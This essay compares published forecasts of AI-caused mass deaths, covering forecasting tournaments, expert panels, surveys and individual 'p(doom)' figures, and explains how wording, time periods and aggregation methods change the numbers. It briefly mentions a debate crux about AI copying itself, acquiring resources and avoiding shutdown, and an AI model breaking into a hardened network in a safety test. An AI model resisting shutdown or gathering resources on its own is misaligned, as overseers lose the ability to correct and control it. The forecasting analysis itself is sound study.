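The 1.5% figure was a forecast of how people would react to a result, and a later survey suggests that the experts' own estimate of the risk has not risen that far. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists questioned after the o3 result was public. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. This group was similar to the earlier one but may have been less worried to begin with, or people may think less of a test once a machine has passed it. AI companies had also tightened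 their safeguards by then.

Parry and colleagues also told participants the results of the eight-week laboratory trial. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Participants said they would put the risk at 0.7% if 25% of novices in a future trial succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it. A fivefold increase in the success rate would only slightly more than double their estimate, presumably because they think other obstacles would remain.

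The epidemic Gates described would kill 10,000 times as many people as one with 100,000 deaths, and there is no agreed way to estimate the chance of the larger from the chance of the smaller. On Cirillo and Taleb's curve for natural epidemics, about 1 in 90 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths would kill a billion people. Applying that ratio to the 1.5% figure gives a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 6,000. The range of tolls in Righetti's main scenario instead implies a ratio of about 1 in 2.5 million, and a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 170 million.

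### A tenth of humanity

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Institute asked about a toll much closer to a billion. It published the results in 2023. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. They made forecasts, worked through them in teams over four stages, and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well.

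One question asked for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The five years are how quickly the deaths have to happen, and participants gave separate answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100. A tenth of humanity was about 800 million people at the time. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports these medians from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists:

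| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

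The AI specialists estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 35 times the superforecasters' figure, but for 2100 their estimate was less than six times as high. Both groups thought extinction was at most a quarter as likely as a catastrophe, which fits Gates's answer on television.

These forecasts also give both numbers needed to calculate expected deaths. A 2.13% chance of 800 million deaths comes to about 17 million expected deaths by 2100, or roughly 220,000 a year. The specialists' 12% gives 96 million, or about 1.2 million a year. Both results could be too low, because 800 million is the smallest toll that counts and the medians may be well below the averages.

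Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups did not substantially change each other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

Superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice the chance they gave for AI. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent human extinction, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters may have thought that work on AI was short of money compared with work on nuclear weapons.

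Engineered diseases weren't in the main tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. In a later survey, superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median expert on biological risk said 3%, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. An attack with a disease designed using AI could arguably fall under either AI or engineered pathogens, so adding the two sets of figures might count it twice.

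### At least a billion deaths

Gates's exact number appears in a much older and rougher survey. At a conference in Oxford in July 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. Millett and Snyder-Beattie later borrowed its figures for extinction, but the survey also asked about a million deaths and a billion. These are some of the medians:

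| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Respondents in 2008 gave AI the same chance of killing a billion people as of causing extinction. They seem to have imagined that an AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone. The misuse that Gates worries about fits better in the row for engineered pandemics, though no respondent had today's chatbots in mind.

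Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They didn't report how many people answered. They also left out blank responses, which would raise the medians if any of them meant zero.

The table is still useful for checking Gates's reported multiple of 50 for bioterrorism over natural pandemics. The survey's respondents thought an engineered pandemic was 40 times as likely as a natural one to cause extinction, but only twice as likely to kill a billion people and half as likely to kill a million. The superforecasters of 2022 put the chance of killing more than 10% of humanity at 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones. The experts on biological risk gave a ratio of 100 to 1, but for extinction. In these surveys, a multiple as high as 50 is plausible only for extinction, not for the billion deaths that Gates talked about.

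Natural pandemics are also one of the few risks for which such guesses can be checked against history. Past epidemics suggest a billion-death epidemic every 1,200 to 8,500 years, which implies a chance of about 1 to 7% between 2008 and 2100. The survey's 5% is within that range, and the superforecasters' 1% is just inside it. The people in these surveys therefore gave reasonable answers about a risk with a historical record, but there is no such record for checking their answers about AI.

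### New forecasts from 2026

The Institute now also surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in monthly rounds, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it again asked about the deaths of more than 10% of humanity (10% is now about 830 million people) within five years.

This time it asked for separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe on that scale:

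| Progress in AI by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In these forecasts, rapid progress makes the catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and more than 12 times as likely by 2030. After the 2022 tournament, superforecasters also more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction, from 0.225% to 1%, when they assumed that AI could cheaply replace human labour by 2070.

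The slow scenario already looks too cautious in some fields. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, OpenAI's models broke into a hardened network without human help, which goes beyond assisting a worker. But the rapid scenario requires very advanced AI, especially for physical work, so the panel's answer for the actual future presumably lies between its answers for the two scenarios.

The 10% estimate under rapid progress is close to the 12% that AI specialists gave in 2022. But the two estimates came from different people under different conditions, so the similarity doesn't show that expert opinion has barely changed.

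The panel thought smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The experts' answer for about 830 million deaths was between 1 and 5%. Participants most often expected the smaller disasters to come from cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. They less often cited deliberate use of AI as a weapon, the danger that Gates stresses.

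Small wording mistakes can also matter. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after a reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the Institute had misframed a question about what other people would predict.

The 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel provide better evidence about a toll like Gates's than the 2008 survey does. The survey used his exact number, but the organisers of the other two worked much more carefully, and the toll they used, a tenth of humanity, is only 17% below a billion. For a biological attack, the 2025 study covered the right kind of event but a far smaller death toll.

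### Who takes part

Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, only 163 completed the survey, and other participants nominated themselves. The researchers acknowledge that this probably attracted people who worry about disasters more than average, and that asking participants only about their own fields may have made the problem worse.

The organisers of the 2022 tournament advertised openly for participants. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* asked anyone interested to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. Among the experts who took part, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a major danger, so some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may reflect who signed up.

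Saeri and colleagues say they chose specialists because general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 AI risks apart. That is a good reason to ask specialists which risks are worse, but a weaker one to trust their probabilities. Saeri and colleagues agree that forecasters with a track record might give more accurate probabilities.

### Who has read the same things

Thirty experts who have read the same reports may be repeating a few people's opinions. For averages, statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent people:

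effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of people, and *r* is how strongly their errors are correlated, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *r* is 0.5, thirty experts are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand to just under two. Nobody knows the real value of *r* for AI catastrophes, but enlarging a panel clearly does not remove the mistakes its members share.

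The tournament's reading material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which may have drawn people's answers towards 5%. The superforecasters saw the same list and still ended far below 5%, so the list can't fully explain the answers. They may have been better at ignoring it, or found its sources less convincing than the specialists did.

Defenders can reply that people also correct each other by sharing information. After Parry and colleagues showed participants the laboratory results and everyone else's forecasts, estimates of the epidemic risk became much more similar. Initially, a quarter of participants had put the risk at or below 0.005% and another quarter had put it at or above 1%. But they saw the results and the forecasts together, so it isn't clear how much they learned from the results and how much they moved towards the group.

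### Very small probabilities

When probabilities are tiny, a question's format can affect people's answers more than their beliefs do. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public about human extinction, the median answer was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller, with another. The wordings differed in whether people answered in percentages or odds and in the example probabilities they saw.

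Experts and superforecasters are presumably less easily swayed, but they can still give inconsistent answers. Sandberg and Bostrom warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total when a question splits a risk into parts. The Delphi participants gave each of 18 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues caution against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and they never asked participants for the total. Asking the same people for it would still be worthwhile, to see whether they would accept a figure close to 85%.

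The superforecasters did better on a similar check. Their separate estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 8%. When asked directly about a catastrophe from any cause, they said 9%, which leaves about one percentage point for other causes.

Forecasters' estimates of how much a finding changes a risk may be more reliable than their estimates of the risk itself. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists all raised their estimates of the epidemic risk when they imagined a trial in which AI helped novices more. People can agree that a finding should double a risk without agreeing on whether the risk was 0.01% or 1% to begin with. Such comparisons may be enough for a government that wants to know which safeguard helps most, but they don't show how likely a billion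 deaths are.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

Weather forecasters learn from their mistakes because they find out the next day whether it rained, but forecasters of global catastrophe may never find out whether their probabilities were right. Superforecasters gave a 99.99% probability that AI would not kill a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, and AI specialists gave 99.65%, so if it doesn't, both groups will look right. For 2100, the probabilities were 97.87% and 88%, so even 78 years without such a catastrophe would not settle which group forecast better.

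*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recognises that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to these dangers because forecasts about them take so long to check. One remedy is reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for every question about a date after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and they scored better the closer those predictions were. The idea is that people who study a question carefully should be able to predict what other careful people will conclude.

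Participants who scored well at predicting others' forecasts tended to be less worried. Among AI specialists, the top fifth, only five people, gave a 3% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, a quarter of the figure for AI specialists as a whole. Hadshar points out that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They belong to a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so a high score might show only that someone knows the community well. There is some evidence that good reciprocal scorers also make better short-term forecasts, but none that they make better forecasts about the end of the century.

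The other reply is to test forecasters on events that happen soon. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The laboratory trial was a more direct test, because it measured a step on the way to a biological attack. In the trial, 6.6% of novices finished without AI and 5.2% finished with it. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%. Virologists, who knew the work best, predicted 30% and 40%.

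Forecasters have made mistakes in opposite directions. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on an exam, and then expected it to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. If they had underestimated AI both times, it would be reasonable to raise their estimates of the death toll risk, but as it is, nobody knows whether to raise or lower them.

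## Why published estimates differ, and how they have been compared

Published estimates of the danger from AI range from a small fraction of 1% to 99.99%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, and the rest arises because people are estimating different events over different periods. A reader can't tell from the percentage alone which event or period it covers.

### Statements by people in the field

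In September 2026, a few weeks before NBC broadcast Gates's interview, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He wrote this after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

People in the industry use "p(doom)" for their informal estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. Axios collected several of these estimates. Elon Musk has said about 20%, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, gave no number but called doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies most modern AI, said 10 to 20% in August 2026, and added that anyone who gives such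 a probability is "just making a wild guess".

These people don't all mean the same thing by doom. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is widely quoted as putting it at 10 to 25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him on the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". It also quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Either outcome could involve billions of deaths or, conceivably, very few.

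Other researchers have referred explicitly to extinction, but their estimates cover different periods and assume different conditions. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

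Details are easily lost when others repeat a figure. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but then described his estimate as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. Hubinger's estimate was for a decade, which ends in 2036 if counted from September 2026. Applying the same 10% to the period ending in December 2030 raises the yearly risk from about 1% to about 2.4%.

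Shendruk's main complaint is that a percentage makes a guess sound scientific. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, similarly argued that the public hears "10%" from a senior researcher as an expert estimate, although nobody has seen AI cause an extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold is right that there is no such record, but its absence counts equally against people who are sure the risk is negligible, and they rarely have to defend a number. A stated probability at least lets others see how large someone thinks the risk is, and Hinton showed that a person can give one while calling it a guess.

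### A survey of thousands, and one philosopher

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 15% took part. Each participant received one of three questions, assigned at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". For the basic version, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

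Low response rates raise the suspicion that mainly worried people replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this fairly well. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, 95% of those who answered any question reached the last one, and people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of superhuman AI also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, so the survey's published figures predate three years of rapid progress.

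The philosopher Toby Ord published much-quoted personal estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 10 from AI that isn't aligned with human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and he allowed for the chance that humanity will take these risks more seriously.

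Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a permanent collapse or an inescapable tyranny as well as extinction. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists his figures in a table of expert opinion as probabilities of human extinction, which is a stronger claim than he made. His definition also leaves out most versions of Gates's scenario, because humanity would probably recover from losing a billion people.

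### The estimates side by side

| Source | Event | Deaths needed to count | Period | Condition | Who answered | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, quoted by Scribner | Events that AI drives | A billion | None | None | One person | No probability |
| Survey at Oxford, 2008 | Superintelligent AI kills people | At least a billion | Before 2100 | None | Conference participants, number unknown | Median 5% |
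| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Catastrophe that AI causes | Over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | None | 88 superforecasters; about 30 AI specialists | Medians 2.13%; 12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | AI-related catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Slow progress in AI by 2030; rapid progress | AI experts | Medians 2%; 10% |
| Biosecurity survey, 2025 | Epidemic that people cause | Over 100,000 | During 2028 | None; AI matches the best virologists on an exam | 46 experts | Medians 0.3%; 1.5% |
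| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | Over a million, or over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2025 to 2030 | No extra precautions | Specialists in AI and its risks | Mean 21% |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None stated | None | None | 1,321 AI researchers | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | None stated | 100 years | Allows for more precautions | One person | 10% |
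| Hubinger, quoted by Gold | AI kills all humans | Everyone | 10 years | None | One person | More than 10% |
| Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None stated | None | None | One person | 10 to 25% |
| Musk; Hinton; Yampolskiy | "Doom" | None stated | None | None | One person each | About 20%; 10 to 20%; 99.99% |
| Irving | Extinction | Everyone | None | None | One person | About 50% |
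| Williams | Extinction | Everyone | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | One person | 70% |

In the table, only the 2008 survey, the 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel give both a toll of roughly a billion and a probability by a date. Their medians run from 2 to 12% by 2100, a much narrower range than in the table as a whole. This suggests that the extreme figures come partly from vaguer questions and from asking only one person, though it doesn't show that the three medians are right.

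### Converting between periods

If a risk stays the same every year, a probability *P* over *T* years corresponds to this yearly chance:

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 2% chance over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is equivalent to about 0.026% a year. The 12% estimate from the tournament's AI specialists is equivalent to about 0.16% a year.

Some estimates that look the same differ when converted to annual rates. Ord and Hubinger both give figures of around 10%, but Ord's covers a century, or about 0.1% a year, while Hubinger's covers a decade, or at least 1% a year. The conversion also widens some gaps. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 at 0.38%. Hubinger's 10% is 26 times as high before conversion and more than 200 times as high per year.

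Converting an estimate for a decade into one for the century is less reliable than the reverse. At a constant rate, a 10% chance per decade would grow to about 54% by 2100, and there is no reason to think Hubinger believes that. Someone who expects the danger to peak when AI first overtakes people could reasonably say 10% for the next decade and only 12% for the century.

The tournament's forecasts don't follow a constant rate either. The superforecasters' medians for the deaths of more than 10% of humanity imply a risk of about 0.001% a year until 2030, 0.036% a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.028% a year for the rest of the century. The yearly risk in the AI specialists' forecasts also peaks between 2030 and 2050. Spreading the superforecasters' total of 2.13% evenly over the period would therefore overstate their forecast of the risk before 2030 about 20-fold.

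An estimate that depends on a condition can be converted into an overall risk only by making further assumptions. Williams's 70% applies if governments and companies neither regulate AI nor slow it down. If there is a 50% chance of that, and the risk is 5% otherwise, the overall risk is 37.5% (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 5%). Williams didn't supply those other two numbers, so his estimate can't be compared directly with Hubinger's.

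### Combining people's answers

Suppose five people put the same risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 13.2% and the median is 5%. Some forecasters prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiply the five odds, take the fifth root, and convert the answer back to a probability. The result is about 3.5%.

The mean, the median and the geometric method all summarize the same five opinions, yet the highest result is almost four times the lowest. Extreme answers also affect them differently. If the most worried person says 99.99%, as Yampolskiy does, instead of 50%, the mean rises to 23.2% and the geometric method gives 18.4%, while the median stays at 5%. If the least worried person says 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric method's result drops from 3.5% to 0.9%.

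The best method depends on why people disagree. If one of the five has the right picture of the world and nobody knows which, each should get a fifth of the weight, which gives the mean. If all five are interpreting the same evidence with some error, the geometric mean of odds is more sensible, because it treats the difference between 0.1% and 1% as serious. People disagree about the basic picture for AI, which favours the mean, but organisers and journalists usually quote medians. In the AI Impacts survey, the median is 5% and the mean is more than three times as high, so a reader who sees only the median gets the lower of two defensible summaries.

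Adding respondents helps only if they bring new information. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey of 241 language models from 33 developers, using the AI Impacts question. The models presumably learned from text that includes many of the estimates in the table, so their 10% is probably closer to a restatement of human opinion than to 241 independent estimates.

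### Differences that no conversion removes

"Extinction or disempowerment" includes outcomes in which people survive, so its probability can't be read as a death toll. Someone who answers 5% may mean a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 4% chance that people survive without any control over their future, or the reverse. AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the answer refers to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. In written comments, some researchers mentioned outcomes other than extinction.

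No multiplier converts the survey's 5% into a chance of a billion deaths. The figure may be too high because it includes disempowerment, which could happen without mass death, or too low because it excludes a catastrophe that killed a billion people but from which humanity recovered.

Estimates of literal extinction are more useful here. If AI kills everyone, it has killed more than a billion people, so Hubinger's figure implies a chance of more than 10% that AI will kill at least a billion people within the decade. How much higher his estimate should be depends on how often he thinks a catastrophe that kills a billion people would stop short of extinction. The tournament's forecasts imply that most would, while the answers from 2008 imply that none would.

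In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked about a scenario close to the one Gates fears. They found that 73% of respondents thought AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. A larger share, 86%, said the same about false information. The researchers point out that "concern" could mean that a scenario is likely, that it would be terrible, or both.

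People who expect the same number of deaths can also give very different figures for AI, because they differ over which deaths to blame on it. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert in the 2026 panel gave a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill over 10% of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance that an AI-related one would. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that some participants argued a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine, because AI is becoming involved in every route to disaster. Others treated nuclear war and pandemics as largely separate from AI.

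### How wording changes the answers

One of the three AI Impacts questions asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". That is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet people who saw this narrower question gave higher answers than those asked about AI advances in general.

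| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The difference between the first two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The same pattern appeared in 2022, with smaller samples. Naming a particular cause probably makes the disaster easier to picture.

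Adding a 100-year limit barely lowered the answers. Respondents may think that nearly all the danger lies within those 100 years, or they may have paid little attention to the limit. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though AI changed enormously between the first survey and the last. This may reflect a settled opinion, or people may write "5%" when they mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

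Forecasts of AI progress in the same survey were even more sensitive to the wording of the question. Researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Someone with the later date in mind would have much less reason to expect an AI disaster this century.

The largest effect on record is the gap between the public's two answers on human extinction, 5% and 1 in 15 million. With 8.3 billion people alive, those probabilities correspond to 415 million and about 550 expected deaths. The people who gave the lower answer had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X", so it is unclear whether the examples or the format mattered more.

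AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers were affected in the same way. A person who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also answered well above 10%, which would be an odd way to express a minuscule chance. And if familiarity with rare events lowered estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should have given lower numbers, but theirs were similar or slightly higher.

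That is a good defence against the idea that respondents mistyped their beliefs, but a weaker one against the possibility that they had no definite belief until they were asked. In that case, a percentage box raises their answers and a list of rare events such as lightning strikes lowers them, so neither version is neutral. Repeating the experiment with AI researchers would help, and would cost little compared with most research on this topic.

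Estimates also vary with who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience at a Harvard event, surveyed before it began, against 16.2% among AI researchers asked nearly the same question. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, which could explain the gap. They also picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and their question included an extra phrase about AI development going "unimpeded", so these differences could have contributed too.

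### Why people still disagree after talking

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) links the disagreement to how much AI experts know about AI safety. Many of those surveyed were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned. Reading about AI safety may make experts more worried, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, which would produce the same pattern.

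In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this more directly by bringing together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. Its 2024 report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, calls one group "concerned" and the other "sceptical". The concerned participants were all specialists, and their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, and their median estimate was 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

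Participants spent dozens of hours reading, writing and arguing with people on the other side. They also searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group changed its estimate much. One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

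The experiment therefore counts against the explanation that one side hadn't heard the other's arguments. Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) traced the remaining dispute to the long-term future of AI and to the burden of proof, which new facts don't easily settle. Sceptics wanted strong evidence before giving much weight to an unprecedented disaster, while concerned participants thought that building something more capable than people is dangerous unless shown otherwise.

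The two groups also disagreed partly about timing. When the Institute asked about the next thousand years, and counted major population declines and very low well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median rose to 30% and the concerned group's to 40%. Many sceptics evidently thought AI could do terrible damage, but much later or in a form other than extinction.

The near-term speed of AI progress seems to explain less. In the 2026 panel, experts' estimate of the risk for 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress by 2030 as with slow progress. If two people disagreed only about which of these scenarios would happen, and each was certain, their estimates would differ by a factor of five, far less than the factor of 170. This comparison is rough because the two studies involved different people and asked about different outcomes.

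The study had 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) presented adversarial collaboration as a method with limits. The study was still more informative than another survey would have been, because it ruled out the idea that a few good conversations would bring the estimates together.

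### Does short-term accuracy help?

Forecasters' records of accuracy have not settled the matter so far. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared people's accuracy on those questions with their forecasts of disaster by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants had no distinctive view of the long-term risk.

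Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the sceptical superforecasters did so by much more than the experts. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%.

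This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' low estimates slightly. The four results all reflect AI improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one forecasting error than to four. Forecasting what AI can do is also different from forecasting how many people it will kill. In the laboratory trial with novices, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. The tournament's participants were also too optimistic about some green technologies, such as hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they didn't underestimate progress in every field.

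More fundamentally, short-term questions are a limited test of how well people can forecast an unprecedented disaster. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That rule would score very well every year until an unprecedented disaster happened, even though it would give the disaster no chance of happening.

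Even if all 38 questions were about rare events, they could reveal little about small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each event a 1% chance, another gives 0.1%, and the first is right. If the events are independent, there is a 68% chance that none of them happens, in which case the second forecaster gets the better score. The test would need about 300 such events to have a 95% chance that at least one happens. There aren't 300 global catastrophes to test forecasters on, so the test has to rely on smaller events, and nobody knows whether skill at predicting those carries over to catastrophes.

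In the check, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. That is a reason to trust the panels in the table more than the individual forecasters, at least on questions where people's mistakes differ.

### Ranking the methods instead of the numbers

Since the estimates can't be checked, researchers have tried judging the methods behind them. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An analysis and evaluation of methods*, reviewed ten ways of estimating the probability of threats to humanity's existence. They collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They judged each method on its rigour, how it handles uncertainty, whether researchers with few resources can use it, and how useful it is for communication and policy.

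They concluded that no method is best for every purpose. They also found that researchers often keep citing figures from poor applications of a method when better ones exist. Millett and Snyder-Beattie did this when they used the 2008 Oxford survey's extinction figures despite doubting them.

Each estimate of deaths from AI does well on some of the four criteria and poorly on others. A p(doom) statement costs nothing and is easy to understand, but it usually comes without a range or any reasoning that others could check. The AI Impacts survey cost about $100,000 in payments to respondents and shows how widely researchers disagree, but each respondent answered alone and quickly. The 2022 tournament took months but made participants explain their reasoning. Righetti's chain of calculations is the easiest to criticise step by step, which is a strength, but it covers only attacks by very small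 groups.

Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that any estimate must take severity into account, because the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe it has to be. In the 2008 survey, for example, respondents thought an engineered pandemic was 15 times as likely to kill a million people as to cause extinction. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum also wrote that past events can't be used to quantify the most severe catastrophes, because those have never happened. That is true of direct counts. Researchers can still extrapolate from smaller events for natural epidemics, but they don't yet have such events for AI.

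Baum thought that better analysis would require large investments. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but argued that researchers could easily improve on both. Each view is partly right. Another eight-week laboratory trial or a tournament lasting years would be expensive, but forecasters can state a number of deaths, a date and a condition at no extra cost. For example, Amodei could add one sentence saying how many people would have to die, and by when, for something to have gone "catastrophically wrong".
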